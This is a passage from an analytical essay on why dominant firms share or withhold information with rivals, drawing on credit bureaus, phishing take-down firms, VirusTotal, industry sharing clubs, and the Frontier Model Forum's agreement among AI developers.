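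Lenders joined early if their borrowers already switched often, since they had little protection to lose. Lenders that hoped to enter markets where borrowers rarely switched also joined early, since they had more to gain from those borrowers' files. The table converts the coefficients of the paper's statistical model into differences in how long lenders waited to join. The first four rows compare lenders that differ by one standard deviation in one characteristic, with the others held equal.

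| Characteristic of the lender | Time until it joined |
|---|---|
| Borrowers switch more often in its existing markets | 39% shorter |
| Borrowers switch more often in markets it might enter | 35% longer |
| Larger total portfolio | 51% shorter |
| Larger share of its existing markets | 50% longer |
| Finances three or fewer types of equipment | 2.4 times as long |
| Lends in two or fewer regions | No clear difference |

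Total size and market share had opposite effects on when lenders joined. Lenders with the most credit files overall tended to join early, while those that knew the most about their own markets tended to wait. A lender with leases spread thinly across the whole country may hold more files than any other without dominating any single market. A company that finances most of the tractors in one region has fewer files but leads the only market that matters to its business.

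The effect of size is less certain than it appears in the table. When Liberti and colleagues counted each lender once and used only its characteristics from before PayNet opened, neither total size nor market share made a significant difference, though switching rates and specialisation still did.

Small lenders may also have waited because joining required a large investment in computer systems, which is harder to afford for a company with 50 customers than for one with 50,000. A specialist that joined late was therefore not necessarily guarding its knowledge.

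The 23 lenders that joined in 2001 and 2002 handed over their files before they knew what they would receive. The typical early member had a larger portfolio than the typical later one and lent in more regions and against more types of equipment. Wells Fargo, a large lender, said that the bureau would work only if significant companies contributed, and that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". This is close to Olson's account, in which a large member acts because it knows the group may otherwise get nothing.

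The early members also expected to use the files themselves. De Lage Landen, another large lender, thought credit models built on the data would cut costs and improve decisions. Large lenders tend to rely on such models, so a standard payment history suits them. A specialist that judges borrowers from long acquaintance gains less from a standard file, and by sharing its own files it gives competitors information they could not easily get themselves.

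The data include only the 218 lenders that eventually joined, because the bureau has no files from lenders that never did. The estimates therefore help explain why some members joined before others, but not why some lenders refused. Two of the ten largest lenders are missing from the data, and they may have had the most to lose.

### The cost of staying outside

Lenders that delayed joining lost customers. Many borrowers used more than one lender, so a member could reveal the payment history of a borrower who also had a contract with a non-member. After a member did so, the borrower's chance of leaving the non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, nearly 25% of the average rate. This estimate compares borrowers of the same lender in the same quarter, so a general decline in that lender's business can't explain the difference.

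A non-member's market share fell as more lenders in its markets joined, by about 8.5% for each doubling of membership. A lender with 10% of a market would drop to a little over 9%. (The paper gives the loss as one-eighth, but its coefficient implies that figure for a 2.7-fold increase in membership.) Late payments among the non-member's remaining customers also rose slightly, though this result is statistically weak. A possible explanation is that the reliable borrowers were the ones leaving, since they had the most to gain from showing their records to other lenders.

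A lender that stayed out to protect its customers therefore lost some of them anyway. Lenders joined sooner when more of their competitors had joined, and a one-standard-deviation rise in membership shortened the remaining time before a lender joined by about 60%. Citibank compared the bureau to a network of cash machines, where a bank had to let other banks' customers use its machines before its own customers could use theirs, and banks outside the network were at a disadvantage.

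The fear of competition was justified, but the measured effect was small. When membership rose by one standard deviation, the largest lender's share of a market fell by about 0.06 standard deviations.

### Who expanded after joining

The lenders that got PayNet started do not seem to have gained the most new business from it. *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016) compared the business of 207 lenders in the year before and the year after they joined. On average, a lender expanded into 9.3% more states and 11.8% more industries. The increase came mostly from lenders with below-median credit outstanding.

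| | Small lenders | Large lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of states | 7 | 25 |
| Growth in states after joining | 16.0% | 2.7% |
| Typical number of industries | 5 | 47 |
| Growth in industries after joining | 17.5% | 3.4% |

Neither growth figure for large lenders is statistically distinguishable from zero. But percentages exaggerate the contrast between small and large lenders. A 17.5% increase is less than one extra industry for a small lender, while 3.4% would be one or two for a large one. A company that already lends in 25 states also has fewer left to enter.

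After large lenders joined the bureau, the share of their clients who were in the smallest quarter of borrowers by total credit rose by 2.6 percentage points, from 7.3%. Very small businesses rarely have audited accounts or press coverage, so lenders that knew them personally had always had an advantage. The bureau's files gave large lenders a substitute for that personal knowledge. A large lender already had far more files than any small lender, but it lacked files on these borrowers.

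Lenders that joined before 2008 expanded by about as much as those that joined later, so joining early brought no visible advantage in growth. But Liberti and colleagues had no data on lenders' costs, and cheaper monitoring of borrowers may have been worth more to a large lender than entering a few new states. They also suggest that the bureau may have offered large lenders discounts to establish its credibility, which would have made joining early less risky than it looked.

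### Large banks that kept their files

According to a World Bank blog post, 26% of countries in a 2010 dataset had no credit reporting institution. Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz compared countries in *Bank competition, concentration, and credit reporting* (2013) and found that a private credit bureau was significantly less likely to emerge where a few banks dominated, and also less likely where new banks could enter the market easily.

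Their explanation is that a large bank has more to lose by sharing its extensive information with smaller banks. This fits the model of the two taxi companies, in which the leader refuses to pool records with a rival that has too few to offer. Ease of entry matters for a related reason, since a new bank has no borrowers to report but could use the bureau to learn which of the existing banks' customers are worth taking.

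Bruhn and colleagues found no significant relationship between bank concentration and public credit registries, which banks have to join. Countries with a few dominant banks may also have problems that hinder credit reporting of any kind, such as weak courts or poor record-keeping, but these should have held back public registries too. The finding therefore makes the banks' own reluctance a more plausible cause, although it does not prove that no relationship exists.

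Australia's largest banks also held back. From March 2014, Australian law allowed lenders to share customers' repayment histories, where previously they had shared little except defaults and credit applications. The four largest banks kept their customers' histories to themselves, and in November 2017 the government announced that it would compel them to share. They began to supply the data before Parliament passed the law in 2021. A smaller lender could have used the histories to identify the large banks' most reliable customers and offer them cheaper loans, and compelling the banks to share did not reduce that risk.

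Large banks may overestimate the danger of sharing. BIIA's *PERC study examines the impacts of full file information sharing on competition* summarises a study by the research group PERC of countries that moved to fuller credit reporting between 1997 and 2011. The study found no meaningful change in banking concentration in those countries. National concentration is a crude measure, because banks could lose many good customers to one another without changing the combined share of the largest few.

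### Companies that hid fake websites from each other

In phishing, criminals copy a bank's website and trick customers into typing their passwords there. Banks hire take-down companies to get the fake sites removed. Each company compiles its own list of fake sites, which it may sell to clients but does not share with competitors.

Tyler Moore, a computer scientist, persuaded two of the larger companies that remove web pages imitating banks, each with about 50 to 100 banks as clients, to show him their lists of these pages. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, that more than a third of the pages were unknown to the company that was supposed to remove them. Often another company had already found the page but did nothing because it had no contract with that bank.

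Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, used six months of lists to measure the delay. Fake sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned late. The difference is clearest for sites on free web hosting. Clayton and Moore (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, report that these lasted an average of 4.3 hours when the responsible company knew about them and 115 hours when it didn't.

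They also estimated how much money the fake sites put at risk over six months and how much would have been at risk if the two companies had shared their lists.

| $ million over six months | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk without sharing | 276 | 32 |
| Money at risk with sharing | 113 | 28.5 |
| Reduction from sharing | 163 | 3.5 |

By these rough estimates, which measure exposure rather than actual losses, sharing would have removed 59% of the risk to A's clients but only 11% of the risk to B's. B seemed to be the leader, with the better list. Clayton and Moore caution that A's clients were bigger and that companies missed a larger proportion of the sites that imitated big banks, so B may not have been any better at searching.

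It is harder to explain why A didn't press for an exchange. Part of the reason may be that the banks and their customers bore the $163 million risk, while A would benefit only if better protection let it charge more or win clients. Moore and Clayton concluded that the banks should force the companies to share, since the banks paid them and would all benefit.

The companies were unwilling to share without payment. In a comment on Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance argued that compulsory sharing would drive the best companies out of the business. They had spent heavily to find fake sites, he wrote, and would move their staff to products they did not have to give away. The banks would then have to rely on the weakest companies. Moore replied, in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle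 phishing?*, that research on other kinds of security had not found free-riding severe enough to drive out the best companies, but he agreed that companies needed a reason to keep searching.

Some companies were not free to share everything. According to a comment from the take-down company PhishLabs, internet providers often supplied the spam in which companies found fake sites, on condition that the companies did not pass the sites' addresses to others.

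The leader also could not easily protect itself by sharing late. One reader suggested releasing the lists after a delay, as sellers of financial news do. Moore objected that a site's address loses most of its value if it arrives late, because the criminals collect passwords for as long as the site is up. For the same reason, a one-day lead over competitors is valuable to a take-down company, which has little wish to give it up.

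Antivirus companies face similar criminals but have shared samples of suspicious software since the early 1990s. One possible reason is that a sample is raw material. A company that receives one still has to work out how to recognise it and its variants, so companies can share samples and compete on how well they use them. The address of a fake website needs much less work. A competitor only has to check it and get the site removed, so a take-down company that shares its list gives away much of what it sells. (Cyveillance's vice president also rejected the comparison with antivirus companies.)

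### Keeping a distance from rivals

Knowledge leaks more easily among firms that cluster in one place. A firm can choose where to build, but it can't expel its neighbours or decide what they learn.

Shaver and Flyer (2000), in *Agglomeration Economies, Firm Heterogeneity, and Foreign Direct Investment in the United States*, argued that firms with the best technology, staff and suppliers gain little from locating near rivals and lose more by it. Firms with the worst have the opposite incentive, so clusters should attract mainly weak firms. Evidence from foreign companies that built new factories in the United States supported this. Location is an indirect test of attitudes to sharing, because firms also care about wages, land and transport. But it can show refusals that membership records miss, since a firm that moves away from its rivals never has to turn down an invitation.

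### When contributors excluded the free-riders

VirusTotal, a website owned by Google, lets anyone submit a suspicious file and see which of about 60 antivirus programs flag it. The companies that make those programs receive the submitted files, which help them improve their products. For years, other companies could pay for access to the results without adding a program of their own.

David Harley of the antivirus company ESET told SecurityWeek that it had been easy to pay a subscription and benefit from others' work without sharing anything. Newer firms, which promoted themselves as "next-generation", used the established programs' verdicts to confirm their own findings. Softpedia's *VirusTotal adds support for CrowdStrike and Invincea scanners* reports that most of the older companies had complained to Google that newcomers were using their work and then marketing aggressively against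 them.

By this point the older companies were sharing samples and also their verdicts on files. A verdict, like the address of a fake website, is close to a finished product, and a competitor can use it without knowing how to analyse the file.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (May 2016) announced that companies making scanning software would now have to add their scanners to the public site to receive the others' results. New scanners would also need certification or independent reviews that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body.

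The rule did not require companies to contribute equally. A company with a mediocre scanner could see the verdicts of 60 others, provided that its scanner passed the tests. But competitors could no longer take part by contributing only a subscription fee, and each newcomer's verdicts were exposed to the same scrutiny as everyone else's.

Some newcomers saw the rule as an attack. SentinelOne, which lost access against its will, said in Firstpost's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* that it had been willing to contribute but that VirusTotal had no way to accommodate it. Other companies said their detection methods were too demanding to run on VirusTotal's system. Critics also suspected the older firms of using the club to protect their position. Trend Micro, one of those firms, publicly supported the rule, and its chief technology officer, Genes, explained its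 support in *All in for security*. Both sides had products to sell, so neither is neutral.

It is unclear how much the excluded firms suffered. *Hacking fears as Google chops 'freeloading' security firms*, a Reuters report reposted by Cybercureme, quotes an executive at Cylance, a newer firm, who said his company was unaffected but many of its competitors' products had stopped working. SentinelOne said it had found a replacement for the data.

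At least some firms accepted the conditions for access. CrowdStrike and Invincea added their scanners, and SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* reports that at least four next-generation companies later joined the standards organisation. The threat of exclusion worked because the older companies had built a pool that newcomers wanted. A single antivirus company withholding its verdicts would have had much less power over the newcomers, since dozens of other programs would still have supplied theirs.

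### Why some leaders joined and others refused

Even the large lenders in PayNet had something to learn, because each borrower is a separate case and no lender had dealt with most of them. Company B, by contrast, already knew most of what it needed to protect its clients. A bank with most of a country's borrowers is in a similar position to Company B, since the files it lacks belong mainly to customers it turned down or never wanted.

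Equipment lenders also had more to lose by staying out of PayNet than take-down companies had by refusing to share their lists. A lender that stayed out lost borrowers to the members, and lost more as the club grew. Take-down companies faced no such pressure while none of them shared. The first to offer its list would have given up its advantage without knowing whether the others would follow, whereas Wells Fargo could expect its files to attract other lenders. A dominant bank may face little pressure to join even after its rivals have formed a bureau, if together they have too few files to threaten it.

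Leaders also seem more willing to share when the shared information does not replace their product. A PayNet member that looked up a borrower still had to fund the loan, price it and know what a used tractor was worth. There is less evidence for this condition than for the other two, and it comes mainly from the contrast between take-down lists and antivirus samples. The condition mattered little to the nuclear utilities that founded INPO, which seldom competed for customers, but a firm whose main product is its knowledge would have more reason to refuse to share.

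## Ways to compensate the largest contributor

When the other members gain more from the leader's findings than the leader loses by sharing them, they can compensate the leader and still be better off. They can pay it money, let it see more of the pool than they do, give it privileges, or promise to stay out of some activity.

### Selling findings to a rival

*Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) again uses the street with a shop at each end, where only one shop knows where every customer lives. If a customer would pay $16 to avoid travelling the whole street, the uninformed shop posts a price of $8. The paper works out what happens when the informed shop reveals one customer's location and the posted price stays the same. The table applies the paper's formulas to four customers.

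| Customer's distance from the buyer's shop | Buyer of the data gains | Seller of the data loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the street | $4.80 | $0 |
| 30% | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| 45% | $1.60 | $6.40 |
| 70% | $0 | $8.00 |

The first customer already shops with the buyer, so the seller loses nothing by revealing where she lives. For the second, any price between $1.60 and $6.40 suits both shops. No price works for the other two, because the seller would lose more than the buyer would gain. The fourth customer, for example, would stay with the seller but pay $8 less.

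A market in findings would probably sort them in a similar way. A leader would gladly sell a report about a flaw in equipment that only its rival uses, but would refuse to sell one that helped the rival win the leader's customers, even if that report could prevent an accident.

The most profitable data sale for the shops harms customers, as selective sharing did. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that if the shops could sell data only about customers who had agreed to it, they would choose a sale that harms no customer. A similar check on the sale of safety findings is hard to imagine, because the people at risk from a flaw usually don't know that anyone has found it.

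Findings are also awkward to sell one at a time, because a buyer can't judge a finding without reading it and then has no need to pay for it. A club can avoid this by charging its members in advance.

### Fees that rise with size

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or FS-ISAC, divides its members into nine tiers according to their industry and their assets, revenue or assets under management. FS-ISAC sets annual dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges partly by the same measures, so large banks presumably pay more. Health-ISAC, a similar club for the health sector, publishes its fees. They include:

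| Member's annual revenue | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $2,400 |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | $15,000 |
| $25 billion to $50 billion | $65,000 |
| Over $100 billion | $95,000 |

Members in every tier get the same benefits, but the largest companies pay about 40 times as much as the smallest. At CI-ISAC, an Australian club that serves critical infrastructure, the top fee is 30 times the bottom one for the same core services.

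If the largest company is also the leader, these fees add to its burden, though only slightly. $95,000 is less than 0.0001% of the revenue of a company in Health-ISAC's top tier, whereas the smallest members pay at least 0.0024% of theirs. But a leader that stands to lose millions in sales needs to be paid, and these clubs charge it a fee instead. The fee also depends on the member's size, not on how much it reports or learns.

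FS-ISAC gives its larger members more in return for their fees. Members in the lowest tier get one log-in to its intelligence-sharing tool, while those in the highest get an unlimited number. Members in the two lowest tiers get no automated feeds, which deliver warnings directly to a member's computers, and those in the next three pay extra for them. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* also allow American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion to take part as "critical notification only" participants. These differences reward members for their size rather than for their reporting, and they leave the smallest firms with less information.

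### Paying members for what they add

A club that wanted to pay members for their findings would have to decide how much each had contributed. Member A deserves all the credit for the 60 findings that only it holds, but the credit for the 13 findings that A and B have in common has to be divided. A standard solution is the Shapley value, which is the amount a member adds to the pool when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

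| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 67 | 30 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 73 | 17 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 70 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The averages add up to the 100 findings in the pool. A shortcut in this case is to split the credit for each finding equally among the firms that hold it. A gets full credit for the 60 findings that only it holds and half credit for the 20 that B or C also holds.

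Suppose each member pays $1,000 for every new finding it learns, and the club distributes the money in proportion to these averages.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for new findings | $20,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Receives for its contribution | $126,000 | $42,300 | $11,700 |
| Net payment received | $106,000 | −$27,700 | −$78,300 |

The money now goes to the leader. C pays the most but still gains if the average new finding is worth more than $870 to it.

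C could object that this method rewards only supply. A finding benefits the club only if some member learns it, so the members that learn also help create the gain. The three firms learn 180 findings in total (20, 70 and 90). If the Shapley value divides those 180 instead of the 100 in the pool, A's share is about 73, B's 55 and C's 51. A has learned 20 itself, so the others owe it the value of another 53. At $1,000 each, that is about $53,000, half of what A received under the earlier method. A could reasonably argue for the earlier method, and C for this one.

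Payment for reports can also be abused. A member could split one finding into ten reports, or claim it already knew a finding it had just read in the pool. The club would need to record who reported what and when, and judge how much each report was worth. If the club paid a flat rate, the leader would report the findings whose disclosure harmed it least and withhold the rest.

### Public money

If C can't afford to pay, a government could pay instead. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a club for American state and local governments, relied on federal subsidies for more than 20 years and charged its members nothing. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* explains that the club introduced fees because federal funding was due to end on 30 September 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the lowest fee was to rise to $1,495 a year, for members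 with budgets under $25 million.

Many members left. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* counts 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local jurisdictions as members in mid-June 2026, after the club had lost more than ten thousand local jurisdictions. Some could not afford the fee, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year. The Center for Internet Security's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* gives a higher figure of more than 5,000 members under the paid model, perhaps because the count was later or used a different method.

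Governments that left still get some of the information, but later. The Center for Internet Security typically posts its security advisories publicly within 72 hours of sending them to members, and releases edited versions of its analysts' reports after a delay of about two weeks. The delay gives governments a reason to pay while still eventually informing those that don't, though criminals can do considerable damage in two weeks.

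MS-ISAC's members don't compete for customers, so the subsidy had to cover only staff and services. A subsidy for the largest firm in an industry would also have to cover what it loses to competitors by sharing information. Only that firm can estimate the loss, and it would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Giving the leader more of the pool

A club can also compensate its largest contributor with information. Under the equal-gain contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose, the firm with the most data receives everyone else's data, and each smaller firm receives just enough to improve its predictions by the same percentage as the largest firm. Relative market shares therefore stay constant, and the largest firm loses no customers to the rivals it has helped.

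For example, suppose a firm with n records has a precision of n/(n + 100), which is the chance that a customer who visits it will buy. Customers choose between two firms in proportion to the firms' precision. The leader has 80 records and its rival has 20.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Precision without sharing | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| Sales per 100 customers without sharing | 32.3 | 4.5 |
| Records under the contract | 100 | 23 |
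| Precision under the contract | 50% | 18.8% |
| Sales per 100 customers under the contract | 36.4 | 5.1 |
| Sales per 100 customers if both share everything | 25 | 25 |

The leader gets all 20 of its rival's records and gives it copies of about 3 of its own. Both firms sell 12.5% more, which is four more sales for the leader and about half a sale for the rival.

Judging by the last row, the firms could do better if the rival paid the leader to share. Full sharing produces 50 sales instead of 41, and Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that it always gives the highest total profit in their model. If the rival gave the leader the profit from 12 of its 25 sales, both would earn more than under the contract. The contract is useful mainly when the firms can't arrange such a payment.

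The contract also gives firms a reason to declare all their records. Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that a trusted body collects the data and sends each firm its allocation. They prove that no firm can gain by hiding records, provided that each additional record improves precision by less than the one before. For example, if the leader declares only 40 of its 80 records, the two firms look more alike, so the contract gives the rival 8 records instead of 3, and the leader's sales drop from 36.4 to 34.8.

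Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel searches from the travel website Expedia. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms, whose software had to predict which type of hotel a customer would book. The contract raised every firm's profit by 8% in the worst case, with two very unequal firms and an easy prediction task. The increase reached 68% with several similar firms and a hard task. A single firm could gain at most 0.04% by hiding records, even though precision did not always rise as smoothly as the proof requires.

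The gains shrink as inequality grows because a leader that already has most of the data has little left to learn, and the contract limits everyone else to the same percentage gain. In the example with 100 records, each firm gains 33% if the leader starts with 60, but only 2.6% if it starts with 95. A very small rival could benefit a lot from the leader's data, but the contract never gives it enough to catch up.

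If the records were findings about dangerous flaws, compensating the leader this way would leave the rival unaware of 77 of the leader's 80 findings, and the rival's customers would bear the risk. An accident at the rival could also harm the leader. In the first case of the leader's decision, sharing everything lowered the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point but left the leader $40 million worse off overall. Suppose that sharing 3 of the 80 findings has 3/80 of the effect on both accidents and competition, while the learning gain and handling cost stay the same. The leader then gains about $8 million, but the rival's risk falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

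A club could send findings about immediate dangers to every member and ration only other material, such as test data and software tools. This would work only if the leader wanted the rationed material enough to join for it. Members would also argue about which findings were urgent, and the leader would know the most about that.

### Influence, legal protection and reputation

Olson thought that large lobbying groups survived by selling their members private benefits, such as insurance or technical journals, and spending some of the income on lobbying. An information club can also offer selective incentives like these, but to encourage reporting, it has to withhold them from members that report nothing.

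Existing privileges mostly depend on size or fees instead, so a firm can often receive them even if it has nothing to report. FS-ISAC allows firms in its top five tiers to sit on the committees that set regional cyber threat levels, and holds a monthly meeting for the security chiefs of firms in the top four. Space ISAC, which serves the space industry, lets Gold members pitch projects to the committee of its vulnerability laboratory three times a year. It tells Platinum members that others will view them as "influencers".

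A club could give its committee seats to the members that report the most. A leader might value these seats highly, because it could use them to steer the industry's safety standards towards what it already does. Smaller members would bear much of the cost. A compulsory $5 million test takes 0.05% of revenue at a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but 5% at a firm with $100 million. The critics who accused VirusTotal's older members of protecting their position had a similar worry. Still, the leader may know best which tests work, so a club that kept it off the committee could end up with worse standards.

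Legal protection lowers the expected cost of sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies privacy and liability protections when they share cyber threat information with the government and each other. A leader benefits more than a smaller member because it has more to report. If each report carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million lawsuit, the expected cost would be $4 million for A's 80 findings and $500,000 for C's ten. But the law doesn't protect a company from rivals that use its reports to win customers, and people harmed by a careless report may lose the chance to sue.

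Companies can't count on this protection lasting, either. The law lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Industry groups warned that another lapse would threaten Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for detecting and patching vulnerabilities. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House of Representatives has included the longer extension in its defence bill, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

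A club can compensate its largest contributor with public recognition, which requires almost nothing from the other members. But members often want their reports to be anonymous, and an anonymous contributor gets no public credit. Outsiders may also conclude that the firm that reports the most flaws has the most flaws. A club could publish which members met a reporting target without revealing what they reported, but a leader with 80 findings would then look no better than a smaller member that had also met its target.

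### Promises to hold back

Members that are behind can compensate the leader by offering not to compete with it. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that compete to develop AI. In each round, a state can pay to do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One transformative discovery will give a lasting advantage to the state that makes it first, but neither state knows how far away it is.

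Two states in a technology race can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. Under the deal, the leader can be sure of winning and doesn't suffer from accidents in the laggard's research. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying to develop it.

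In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Share | Hold back |
| 3 or more | Withhold | Hold back if the leader shares |

They call this the Goldilocks effect. The leader shares with a close rival because that rival might win, whereas the leading taxi company shared only with a close rival because such a rival had useful records to offer. If losing the race would hurt the leader much less, the leader in this example won't share with a rival at any distance. In other cases, accidents are so damaging that the leader will share with a rival however far behind it is, much as accident spillover can give a firm a reason to help a careless competitor.

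Paying the laggard often can't secure the same restraint as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries, the gap grows until the laggard has no hope of catching up and the leader can stop paying. If this happens at a gap of ten, then at a gap of nine the laggard expects the leader's next discovery to end the payments, so it starts racing. The leader foresees this and stops paying at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to race at eight, and so on back to the beginning. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager also find cases where only money works. Payments are more likely to prevent racing when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect the payments to last longer.

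Either state could cheat, the laggard by doing research in secret or the leader by hiding its discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if one side can't directly observe the other's cheating. For example, if the transformative discovery is probably a long way off, the laggard has little reason to do secret research, because it would have to pay for years of work while the leader was giving it technology for free.

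Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added that promise after other states objected to giving up weapons for nothing. About 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. It is hard to measure how much the treaty contributed to this, and some of the studies they cite found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

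Competing firms would have trouble copying this bargain. If smaller firms promised to stay out of a market in return for the leader's findings, competition authorities would probably treat the promise as an illegal agreement to divide the market. It would also leave customers with fewer firms to choose from, and it wouldn't stop a firm outside the club from entering. Narrower promises are more practical. PayNet's lenders accepted that they could not search one another's files for new customers. A club's members could likewise promise to use a finding only to repair their own systems, and never to advertise against the firm that reported it. That would reduce the leader's competitive loss without hiding anything from the others.

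### What the smallest member would learn

In the three-firm club, C would learn 90 new findings if A joined and every firm shared everything. The table shows how each form of compensation would change that number, assuming the compensation was enough to persuade A to join.

| Compensation for A | Who bears the cost | What C learns |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from members | The members that learn the most | 90 findings, if C can pay |
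| Public subsidy | Taxpayers | 90 findings, while the funding lasts |
| Greater access for A | B and C, which stay less informed | About 1 finding |
| Influence, legal protection or reputation | Members that must adapt to A's standards, or people who can no longer sue | 90 findings |
| A promise of restraint | Members that give up a product or line of research | An older finding each time A makes a new one |

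The figure for greater access comes from applying the contract of Colin-Mourre and colleagues to the three firms, using the precision formula from the example. B would learn about 5 findings instead of 70.

C would also learn slowly under a promise of restraint, but it would need A's newest findings less, because it couldn't have an accident with a technology it had given up. Under the contract that gives A greater access, C would keep selling products like A's while knowing about few of the flaws A had found in them.

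## Sharing among frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the same customers, and an accident at one can bring new rules for all. The lead also changes hands often, so a company that is ahead now may soon want its rivals' findings.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make up the Frontier Model Forum. Their agreement to share information is voluntary, and every member has signed it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

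- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. PayNet could expel a lender that misreported its files, but a Forum rule requiring companies to report would need those companies' support.

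The agreement lets members use one another's findings only for safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing models and repairing a member's own systems. These limits should reduce the leader's competitive loss, but they are hard to police. For example, a member may use a rival's report to create training data that closes a known safety gap, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the same data also made its model a better product.

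The club does not include the developers whose accidents its members may have most reason to fear. According to its *Membership*, the Frontier Model Forum asks applicants for proof that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of commitment to safety, and a willingness to contribute. A careless developer would probably not qualify. Some dangers don't come from large companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which freely available AI models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

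### What members say they have shared

Before the agreement, the Forum had briefed its members on lessons from jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and from OpenAI's threat reports. The two companies gave up very little by this, since they had already made the information public.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members "have successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers. It mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and credits the exchange with helping companies make their models safer. But it doesn't give the number of reports by member, so readers can't tell whether one company supplied nearly everything or all six supplied equal amounts.

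None of the update's examples is a dangerous capability, the kind of finding a leader would probably be most reluctant to share. However, a few examples in a short update are weak evidence that members withhold such findings.

The exchange that outsiders know most about protects the members' own profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which often costs much less than building a model from scratch. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the figures. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part.

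Companies can easily share reports about copiers because the reports don't help rivals compete. If Google tells Anthropic which accounts have been collecting its model's answers to train a copy, Anthropic can block them, but its own model becomes no more attractive to Google's customers. The company whose models attract the most copiers probably also has the most to report and the most to gain from stopping them, so it fits Olson's account of the largest member unusually well. Distillation can also be a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the exchange doesn't show whether members would share a finding that helped a rival compete.

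Even this exchange carries legal risk. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies have since signed a separate declaration, committing to provide early warnings of problems and allow some independent testing. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, and two developers outside the Forum, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta belong to the Forum but have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce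 the declaration.

### A lead that changes hands

The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. It counts 17 changes at the top of that index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In Olson's example, by contrast, the same estate owner has the largest property every year.

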